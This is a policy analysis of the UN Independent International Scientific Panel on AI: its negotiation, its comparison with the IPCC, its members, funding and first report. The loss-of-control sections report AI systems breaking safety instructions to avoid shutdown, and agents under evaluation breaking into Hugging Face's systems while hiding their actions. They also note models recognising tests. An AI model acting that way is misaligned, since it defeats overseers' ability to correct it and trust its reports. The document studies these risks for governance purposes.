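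Business and rights groups agreed more often than one might expect. Both objected to the zero draft's description of the Dialogue as "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder" because they feared governments would hold the real discussions separately. ICC proposed returning to the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the resolution now has nearly those words. The G77 had wanted two tracks, but the resolution instead follows wording the G77 had accepted in 2024. The groups disagreed about who should serve on the Panel. ICC and CCIA wanted people from industry because much of the expertise is there, while the joint letter treated company influence as a threat.

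The number of a group's requests that appear in the final text does not reliably show its influence, because several groups often asked for the same thing. The rule against new research, the ongoing disclosures and the choice of Geneva for the first Dialogue all match requests in at least one group's letter, but any of them might have happened anyway. Geneva, for instance, suited rights groups that considered New York unsafe for some campaigners in the political climate of 2025, but it also allowed the UN to hold the Dialogue beside an ITU summit on AI that was already planned.

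When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the G77, said the bloc had shown considerable flexibility but warned that nobody should take this as "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Of the priorities it listed, the bloc had done well on capacity-building and reasonably well on participation in nominations. It had obtained little on a clear outcome for the Dialogue. On continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework, it had obtained only a clause that leaves the future of both bodies open. The G77 has most reason to raise these last two demands again in 2027.

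## Comparison with other international scientific panels

Governments gave up any right to approve the AI Panel's reports when they wrote its terms. They have kept that right in the two best-known panels of this kind, on climate change and biodiversity, where they have a say at almost every stage of the work.

A government that expects to dislike an expert body's findings can narrow the body's scope, influence the choice of its members, change the text of its reports, delay its work, or withhold funding. The table compares five bodies on each of these points.

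| | IPCC (climate) | IPBES (biodiversity) | Chemicals panel, at its founding in June 2025 | International AI Safety Report | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree each report's outline | Governments agree the work programme | Still partly disputed | General-purpose AI, as agreed at a 2023 summit | Civilian AI, existing research only; the Panel picks its topics |
| Members | Governments elect the leaders, who choose authors, largely from nominees | Elected experts choose authors, mostly from government nominees | Conflict-of-interest policy still a draft | The chair leads a team of independent writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints |
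| Text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments approve the summary | Clearance procedure still a draft | Advisers comment, the writers decide | No government approval |
| Calendar | Governments must agree it; deadlocked since 2024 | Governments agree it; about three years per assessment | Procedure for the work programme still a draft | Timed for international AI summits | One report a year, fixed by resolution |
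| Money | Voluntary contributions, under a budget all members must agree | Voluntary contributions | Interim arrangements | The British government pays for the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments and publishes a full assessment of climate research every six or seven years. IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, has 150 member states that meet once a year, according to Stakeholder Forum's *Science Bodies for the Triple Planetary Crisis* (2025).

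The chemicals panel, which also covers waste and pollution, is the newest of the three. IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, reported that a week of difficult talks in Uruguay ended with the panel's scope, objectives and functions still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Governments also argued over how the panel would make decisions. They left these questions to their own later meetings, whereas the AI Panel's experts have to write their own procedures.

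The International AI Safety Report has no member states. The British government commissioned it after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an AI summit. About 100 experts write it, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also co-chairs the AI Panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers have the final say, which protects the text well from political interference. However, the report depends on the British government for its staff and money, and most countries had no part in commissioning it.

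### How governments approve a summary

The IPCC's procedures (2013) define three levels of endorsement. Governments "accept" a full report, which can run to more than a thousand pages, without discussing it line by line. The synthesis report combines the findings of the other reports, and governments "adopt" its longer part section by section. Only the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read, needs "approval", which requires governments to discuss and agree on every line.

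Approval comes after several years of work. Governments first agree on an outline. Authors write a draft, and other experts normally have eight weeks to review it. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft, and governments also comment on the draft summary. The authors revise the summary once more and take it to a meeting of member governments that lasts about a week.

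The scientists chairing the meeting take delegates through the summary sentence by sentence. Any delegation may object or propose different wording, and the authors, who also attend, advise whether the new wording still matches the underlying chapters. If delegates cannot settle a passage quickly, the chair sends it to a smaller contact group, which brings a proposal back to the full meeting. The chair moves on when nobody objects. If no wording satisfies everyone, delegates usually drop the passage.

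Delegates then accept the full report in a single decision. Apart from minor edits, its authors may change it afterwards only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

In practice governments can remove a correct finding much more easily than insert a false one, because IPCC authors would object to the false one. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) quotes Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and IPCC author, as saying that "any diplomat can veto any sentence." Most vetoes are only threatened, however. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval, except in politically sensitive passages on which governments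 could not agree.

### The figures governments removed in 2014

The best-known deletion happened in Berlin in April 2014, at the meeting to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income. Emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil were growing fast. According to the news site GPS Daily, upper-middle-income countries accounted for 75 per cent of the global rise between 2000 and 2010 by one such grouping.

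Governments were preparing for the 2015 Paris climate talks, where figures on emissions by country group could be used to argue about who should do more. Rich countries disliked the attention to their past emissions, and emerging economies disliked the attention to their recent ones. David Victor, an American political scientist who helped write the report, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. When time ran short, delegates removed all the country-group material (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*).

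Delegates also cut a separate section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to write it, estimated that they removed almost 75 per cent of it, and called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them".

That July the journal *Science* published three papers by report authors, who disagreed about what had gone wrong. Victor and two colleagues thought that a few countries should not be able to block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. Victor doubted that talking to governments earlier would have helped, since almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the dispute.

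Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, replied that complaints of government overreach were too simple. Sorting countries by income group is not neutral, because some countries change group quickly, a few large ones dominate the totals, and the result depends on which year's incomes are used. A delegate could therefore object to the figures without rejecting any of the underlying data. Dubash and colleagues also argued that approval gives governments a sense of ownership they would not have over an ordinary technical report.

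In the remaining paper, Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the report, and Jan Minx proposed presenting several viewpoints on questions that mix facts and values. Edenhofer warned that the IPCC would otherwise risk becoming less relevant to policy, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from his research institute in Potsdam, PIK.

Defenders of the process answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that the full report still contained everything. Stochastic Trend (2014), an economics blog, noted that some of the deleted figures also remained in the Technical Summary, which researchers write without government approval. This is true, but few people read the longer documents. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter by the political scientist Hannah Hughes, describes the government-approved summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products,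 with sentences and figures that are reused in ministers' speeches and climate negotiations.

The defenders' other reply was that approval binds governments to the findings, but it binds them only politically and loosely. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) reports that governments adopted the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, yet the United States refused to endorse its findings. Approval may still make it more awkward for other governments to dismiss a report, though one refusal cannot show how often they do so. Governments also continued to press for weaker wording. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes the United States, China and Saudi Arabia softening the summary approved in 2023.

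The 2014 summary is a clear case of dilution. The IPCC itself was resilient, because it kept its mandate and published the full report.

### The stand-off over the next climate reports

Governments can also affect a report before it is drafted. In 2028 the parties to the Paris Agreement will complete their second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress meant to guide their next national targets. The IPCC is preparing three reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Since January 2024 its member governments have failed six times to agree when to publish them.

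Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports published in time for the stocktake, while India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want a slower schedule (Jayanta Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choices to four schedules (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). Two would publish all the reports by October 2028. A third would publish the report on cutting emissions in February 2029. The fourth and slowest, which reflects Saudi and Indian preferences, would publish the impacts report in April 2029 and the emissions report in July 2029.

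Both camps in the IPCC's dispute over its report schedule said they were defending poorer countries at the October 2025 session in Lima. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) quotes Kenya calling a realistic timeline "a great equalizer", because small ministries struggle to review several long reports back to back. India argued that the global stocktake is not the IPCC's concern and that no IPCC rule requires reports to meet the stocktake's deadline. Grenada and Antigua and Barbuda answered that the proposed schedule was no more rushed than the previous one. Vanuatu said that delay would deprive countries of science they needed for international meetings.

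Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia would benefit from a delay if it meant a stocktake without an up-to-date report on cutting emissions. But that does not explain the position of Kenya, or of South Africa, which also found the schedule too compressed. The record of what delegates argued is a poor guide to their motives.

The dispute has spread to the budget. In Lima, Saudi Arabia asked to delete two paragraphs that only took note of forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, saying the paragraphs would prejudge the timetable. More than a dozen delegations debated the request before settling on a footnote. The IPCC's voluntary contributions were falling, and it faced a shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs for 2025.

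The Addis Ababa meeting ended with neither a timetable nor a budget beyond 2026. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend its existing funds on everyday work and meetings, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained in Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called it a "severe compromise". Robert Vautard, a senior scientist, told Le Figaro that the IPCC's optimistic press release was "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

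More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and unreliable electricity would keep them from participating fully online. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries did. The timetable now can't be settled until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

According to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), Skea had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted more time have probably got it without persuading anyone, which supports Bloomfield's argument that delaying a change is often as good as defeating it.

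The AI Panel is better protected on this point because a General Assembly resolution requires it to report annually, so governments do not have to agree on the date each year. However, its funding is also insecure.

### A proposal for a council of 40 states

While governments were negotiating the AI resolution, three Oxford scholars, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), proposed a compromise between IPCC-style approval and full independence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended replacing the larger of the zero draft's two committees with a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place.

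The council would approve the slate of experts, any budget and the annual report. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to government or industry would write that report, drawing on four working groups covering capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 of the 40 states) voted to change it. A state that lost such a vote, or did not want one, could add a footnote recording its dissent. Separate councils for companies and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed. The footnotes seem intended to let a government object without leaving or blocking everyone else, though the proposal does not describe them that way.

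Under these rules, Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia could not have removed the country figures in 2014 by themselves. They would have needed 23 more votes, or would have had to explain their objections in public.

The two-thirds rule has weaknesses, however. If seats matched UN membership, the G77 and China would hold about 28 of the 40, one more than they would need to rewrite any sentence. The bloc rarely votes as one, so the danger may be remote, but it would have worried European negotiators. The council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the report, so fourteen states could block approval and demand changes that they lacked the votes to make directly. Morse and colleagues call the experts' text the default for adoption but do not explain what would happen if a report fell short of two-thirds.

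They expected political involvement to give reports more publicity and more influence on policy, which is close to Dubash and colleagues' argument for approval. They also thought a yearly cycle was too fast for the IPCC's consensus rule.

### Why independence won, and what it left open

No draft of the AI resolution included a council with power over the text. Oweke's account of the talks suggests that the Panel became independent partly because governments could agree to stop technology companies and UN agencies from steering it, but could not agree on a role for themselves.

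In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making, and an elected bureau applies them. The AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both set and apply such rules, without guidance from the resolution. Oweke adds that most of the 40 members are unfamiliar with UN procedure and that they meet mainly online.

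The resolution does not specify how the Panel should choose evidence, who reviews its drafts, or whether members may publish a dissent. The IPCC has written rules on many of these matters. The rules set minimum review periods, and after a report is final the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check whether an objection was ignored.

The AI Panel can adopt similar rules at any time, and that freedom is an advantage for a new body in a fast-moving field. But until the Panel has clear rules, a government that dislikes a finding can attack the way the Panel reached it, which is easier than disputing the evidence.

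### Where the comparison fails

AI changes much faster than the climate or climate research. Copying the IPCC's three eight-week rounds of review would take the Panel 24 weeks, nearly half of its year. The Panel can publish thematic briefs between reports, but with less scrutiny. Oweke notes that long cycles allow the older panels to review their drafts so thoroughly. The International AI Safety Report deals with the same problem by issuing shorter updates between editions.

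The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to avoid long reviews than to avoid government approval. An approval meeting takes about a week, which an annual report could accommodate. The greater risk is that a body working by consensus fails to agree in that week. A climate report delayed by six months is still useful, but an assessment of AI capabilities delayed that long may describe models that developers have already replaced.

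Climate scientists rely largely on public data from weather stations, satellites and published models, so an oil company that dislikes the results cannot withhold the temperature record. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and can exert pressure by withholding it, which none of the five points covers. Morse and colleagues hoped that regular meetings with a council of companies would encourage firms to share what they know.

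The IPCC's rules would not make it easier for the AI Panel to use companies' confidential test results. IPCC authors may cite unpublished material, but reviewers must be able to see it. A company that showed the Panel confidential results would probably refuse to let outside reviewers read them. The Panel could then leave the results out, or use them and ask readers to trust it. Published research has its own bias because, as Oweke points out, industry funds much of it and favours work on commercial uses over the study of social effects. The Panel can only synthesise existing research, so it cannot correct this bias directly.

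Experts also disagree more about the largest risks from AI than about the main cause of climate change. Victor said in 2014 that there was "tremendous consensus" behind the IPCC's statement that humans had caused most of the recent changes in climate. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report found no such consensus on loss of control over AI. Some experts thought it implausible within several years, others thought it likely, and others considered it fairly improbable but serious enough to need attention.

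Line-by-line approval would be more dangerous under these conditions. IPCC authors can resist a misleading change because they usually agree on what the chapters support. On AI, a delegate who wanted to delete or exaggerate a warning could quote a respected expert in support. The IPCC's practice of presenting competing views with significant scientific support would be more useful to the AI Panel, and Morse and colleagues recommended something similar.

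The comparison works better for less technical subjects. The 2014 dispute was about how to group countries, not the physics of warming, and the Panel has to make many similar choices. For example, a chart of computing power per person could show India as left behind by rich states, while a chart of total computing power could show it as a rising competitor. Indian diplomats would probably prefer the first chart in a debate about funding, and checking the data could not settle which one to use.

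Governments fought over the 2014 figures largely because they expected the figures to be used in treaty negotiations. No AI treaty is under negotiation at the UN, so governments have less reason to fight over the Panel's charts. They would have much more reason if the Assembly began work on a convention and delegates started quoting the Panel's reports.

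## The AI panel's first year: members, report and criticism

The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. Governments had no right to change the report. Any influence they or companies had must have come through the choice of members, money, or members' own sense of what would cause trouble.

### Who sits on the Panel

At that first meeting the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, won the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the more than 2,600 applications came from over 140 countries, and the 40 members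 are 19 women and 21 men.

The table sorts the panel's members by UN regional group and by the main job given in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Several members have more than one job, so choosing their employer column involved some judgement.

| UN regional group | Members | University | Company | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
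| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Africa | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 7 | 7 |

The last column covers Ressa, three people at public research bodies in Australia, China and Singapore, the chief AI officer of a health charity, and two members with no employer listed.

The Western group has 15 seats on the panel, though fewer than 30 of the UN's 193 states belong to it. Africa's 54 states have eight seats. The zero draft of the founding resolution proposed a larger committee with eight seats for each region.

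Nationality is also an unreliable guide to where members work. Eight have posts at American universities, though only two are American, and four of the eight Africans are professors in Europe or North America. Working abroad may protect some members from pressure by their own governments, but it also means that fewer work in developing countries than the table suggests.

Four members work for large American technology companies: an Ethiopian at Microsoft, a Frenchwoman at Google DeepMind, a German at Meta and an Italian at Salesforce. The limits of two members per nationality and two per affiliation do not prevent this. Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

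### Rules, interests and money

Each member is legally a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Members must also disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest. Three editors lent by the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the High Commissioner's office. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

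These rules tell members how to behave but give outsiders little to check. A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden reported in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that they had found no published declarations of individual members' interests and no account of how members rank topics or settle disagreements. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They compared the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' interests; the World Health Organization, which discloses them before meetings; and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

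The Panel's report cites Google's AlphaFold and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat, each made by a company that employs a Panel member. AlphaFold and Llama would belong in any survey of AI. GigaChat is a less obvious choice, and the report's source for it is a post by Sberbank's developers. The report also lists AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, among existing forums for discussion between developers, governments and scientists. Andrei Neznamov, the Sberbank manager to whom Ukraine objected in February, may have had nothing to do with either passage. Readers cannot tell, because the Panel does not disclose who drafted what or whether anyone recused themselves.

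The report lists four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding. They found it awkward that a body worried about rich countries and firms should depend on three rich governments and a philanthropy funded by a technology fortune. They proposed pooled funding, a conflicts committee with rules on when members must stand aside, and a clearer separation from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy role. The critics disclose ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the outlet that published the article has received Omidyar money.

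Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge in the British newspaper Byline Times. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Such conflicts are a reason to check the Panel's work, but they do not prove that money changed it. Four days before the article, the Panel had published a brief that investors in OpenAI are unlikely to have wanted, about a security breach by agents the company was testing. Money could still have subtler effects, such as on which subjects get attention first.

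### What the Panel found

The members met for three days in Madrid in April, held more than 60 online meetings and, by Ressa's account, wrote the text in about a month and a half. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow. The report shows signs of haste. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives the earlier year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States.

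The findings cover seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance.

The Panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months, and the most advanced models' success rate at reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. Measurement had not kept up with these capabilities. Models can recognise that they are being tested, and developers design most of the safety tests for their own products.

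The benefits of AI depended heavily on how and where it was used. AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice exercises but underperformed when tested later. A version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test results.

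AI was already causing considerable harm. People had used it to turn pictures of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexual deepfakes. Translation software had mistranslated a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, as one about intravenous insecticides. The evidence on jobs was divided. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

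The Panel interpreted its mandate broadly. Negotiators had removed "capabilities" from the list of things the Panel would assess, but members said their mandate was to assess the "state, risks and capabilities of AI". They also chose the less restrictive reading of the ban on military topics. They left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks, but wrote at length about AI that finds flaws in widely used software.

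### How the report handles disagreement

The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. The report contains no minority opinions and no confidence scale like the IPCC's.

The report records disputes in the outside research. Economists' forecasts, for example, range from under 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. A closing chapter lists seven areas where the Panel could not draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment, and the use of AI by terrorists to make biological weapons.

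Tucker and colleagues thought the members had smoothed over their differences and should have set out competing views side by side, with the evidence for each. At the launch, Ressa called the report the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling, according to a United Nations transcript. With 40 scientists who must agree, she said, "You build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

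On that account, scientists rather than diplomats diluted the text as part of the Panel's method. Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. No one outside the Panel can confirm this, but if true, it would support choosing members to serve in a personal capacity.

### How much space each framing gets

The evidence chapter consists largely of 57 lettered points under eight headings. Assigning each point to the one framing that its main claim supports gives a rough measure of balance. In this count, disinformation and deepfakes fall under harm to people, hacking under catastrophic risk, and reliance on a few suppliers under sovereignty. Points about measuring AI or getting good results from it belong to none of the five framings.

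| Framing | Points | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to human rights | 17 | Deepfakes, manipulation, privacy, children |
| Catastrophic risk | 11 | Loss of control, deception, cyberattacks |
| Unequal access | 9 | Languages, skills, computing power |
| Security and sovereignty | 6 | Reliance on a few firms and states |
| Regulation as the danger | 0 | |
| None of the five | 14 | Uses in health and education, benchmarks |

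Another reader would sort some points differently. Seven points in the last row are about what countries need before AI becomes useful, and moving them to the unequal access row would raise that row's total to 16, almost as many as human rights.

Tucker and colleagues argued that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, gave existing harms much thinner treatment, and in doing so matched the research interests of some prominent members. The count does not support the claim about space, but the criticism fits better with how the Panel presented its work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives as its "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and the longest case study is about hacking. The group's underlying complaint also stands, because the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics.

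None of the report's points addresses the Trump administration's view that rules are themselves a danger. The closest passages are a sentence elsewhere in the report on contradictory national rules and compliance costs, and a warning that banning children from generative AI would deprive them of useful applications. The Panel lists the effectiveness of regulation among its evidence gaps, but not the cost of regulation. An American official could fairly ask whether members looked for research on that cost.

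### A definition without designers

The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) compares this definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed" in 2024, but the Panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.

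The Panel's wording could affect policy. If a chatbot flatters a disturbed user into a delusion, an official who starts from the Panel's definition may look for a fault in the chatbot before asking who trained it to please users. Salvaggio's best example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", although companies trained them in ways that encouraged it and then released them. Many small governments without their own AI researchers may copy the definition.

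But the definition is weaker than the rest of the report. Elsewhere the Panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that decisions about design and deployment are the main cause of harm. Bengio made a similar point at the launch, saying that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". Salvaggio also traces the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk. That is speculative, because the OECD had removed human objectives from its definition three years earlier and nobody outside the Panel knows who drafted the sentence. The complaint about missing workers is stronger. The report mentions the people who label data for AI companies only in passing, as part of a supply chain that needs more study.

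### Loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability or date.

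The wording probably survived because pessimists and sceptics can both agree that there is no guarantee. The International AI Safety Report had described experts in 2025 as divided over how likely loss of control was. The Panel's text does not describe that division, and loss of control is not among its seven evidence gaps. Critics could call this alarmism if they think the danger is remote, or dilution if they think it is close.

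The Panel returned to the subject sooner than it had planned, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, on that breach, as an "advance unedited version" for the week when world leaders gather in New York. The July report had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for the briefs.

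The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The immediate lesson of the breach was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, but panel members were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not accept uncertainty about it as a reason to expect AI to stay controllable.

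Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical puzzle and gives too little weight to legal liability. They also asked why the Panel had chosen this case. The Panel's release addresses part of this criticism by putting the cybersecurity lapse first and citing incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models. In July the Panel had also written that liability rules need to deal with AI agents. But the release is much more specific about the agents' goals than about what OpenAI should be held responsible for.

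The two explanations can both be true, since a careless company can also have trained an agent to pursue the wrong goal. The Panel's choice of topic is harder to judge. The format is meant for fast-moving issues, so an incident two months old was a natural choice, and a brief on child safety could have waited. But every urgent brief on agents delays one on a slower harm, and the Panel has published no rule for choosing between them.

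### Surveillance without governments

The Panel wrote that AI has made it possible to monitor whole populations, and that governments and businesses can use this for "enhanced societal control". It considered data collection on this scale a formidable challenge to the right to privacy. These are strong statements for a UN document, though the Panel did not mention police cameras or name any government in them.

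The Panel was much more willing to name countries and companies on other subjects. It gave the American and Chinese shares of computing power, and named Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA where relevant. But it was as discreet about elections as about surveillance. It described calls in which cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" urged people not to vote, and mentioned only in a footnote that Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. Its list of dominant suppliers placed ASML in Europe, NVIDIA in the United States and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in "East Asia".

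The wording on TSMC avoids an argument with China and deprives the reader of very little, and UN editors may have supplied it by habit. Leaving governments out of the discussion of surveillance is a more serious omission, because readers have to follow the references to learn where the monitoring happens. The omission could be a sign of dilution or reflect a decision to describe global patterns. Successive drafts might show which, but the Panel has not released any.

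Some findings would still annoy authoritarian governments. The Panel cited a study of 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter control of the media more favourably, and suggested that such control may influence AI through the models' training data.

### Concentration of computing power

The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91 per cent of all notable models came from private companies. The Panel warned that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. It also said that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

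These findings suit neither of the leading powers, and the Panel's proposed direction suits the United States even less. Members wrote that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks with developers. The American government had rejected both ideas. Most of the Panel's audience, however, already wanted to hear its message. At the launch Bengio recalled that states had asked many questions about the AI divide, concentrated power and sovereignty when he and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in June.

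*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argued that the proposed remedies for AI concentration would make it worse. A country can build its own data centre and still rent Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, run OpenAI's models and buy NVIDIA's chips, so spreading AI quickly gives the same few firms more customers. McNeil thought a global AI fund would also do this if it relied on those firms for money, models and computing power.

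The Panel had anticipated part of the objection, warning that countries may "gain access to AI while losing practical control" over it. It also mentioned the fund in only one sentence, saying that it may help. McNeil wanted the Panel to recommend reforms that would redistribute control, but the Panel's mandate forbids that. The criticism is stronger on the options that members did list, because a list can favour one policy even if nobody recommends it. The options include cheap access to companies' models and credits for computing power, but not breaking up or taxing dominant firms.

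### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

Reporters at the launch repeatedly raised this question. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Another pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing the climate without getting governments to act.

Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He said that people who had seen the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised separating facts cleanly from preferences. The Dialogue, where governments are represented, would deal with policy. Ressa added that this approach made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

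The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since governments have fewer grounds for attacking a finding that comes without instructions. In practice, the report does not fully separate the two. The chapter on human rights describes a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it as "the most urgent governance shift required". Another passage states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

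The co-chairs also express their own policy views publicly. On 23 September, two days after the brief, Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks and called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He had said at the launch that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the UN. Governments that oppose licensing may not distinguish what he says as a scientist from what he says as co-chair.

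### Chinese readings

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered both documents without hostility. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) listed the seven domains, explained that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete, and quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm.

In September, Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) identified both companies involved in the breach as American. It repeated the Panel's most serious conclusions but omitted the comparison with safety practices in aviation and medicine and the fact that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

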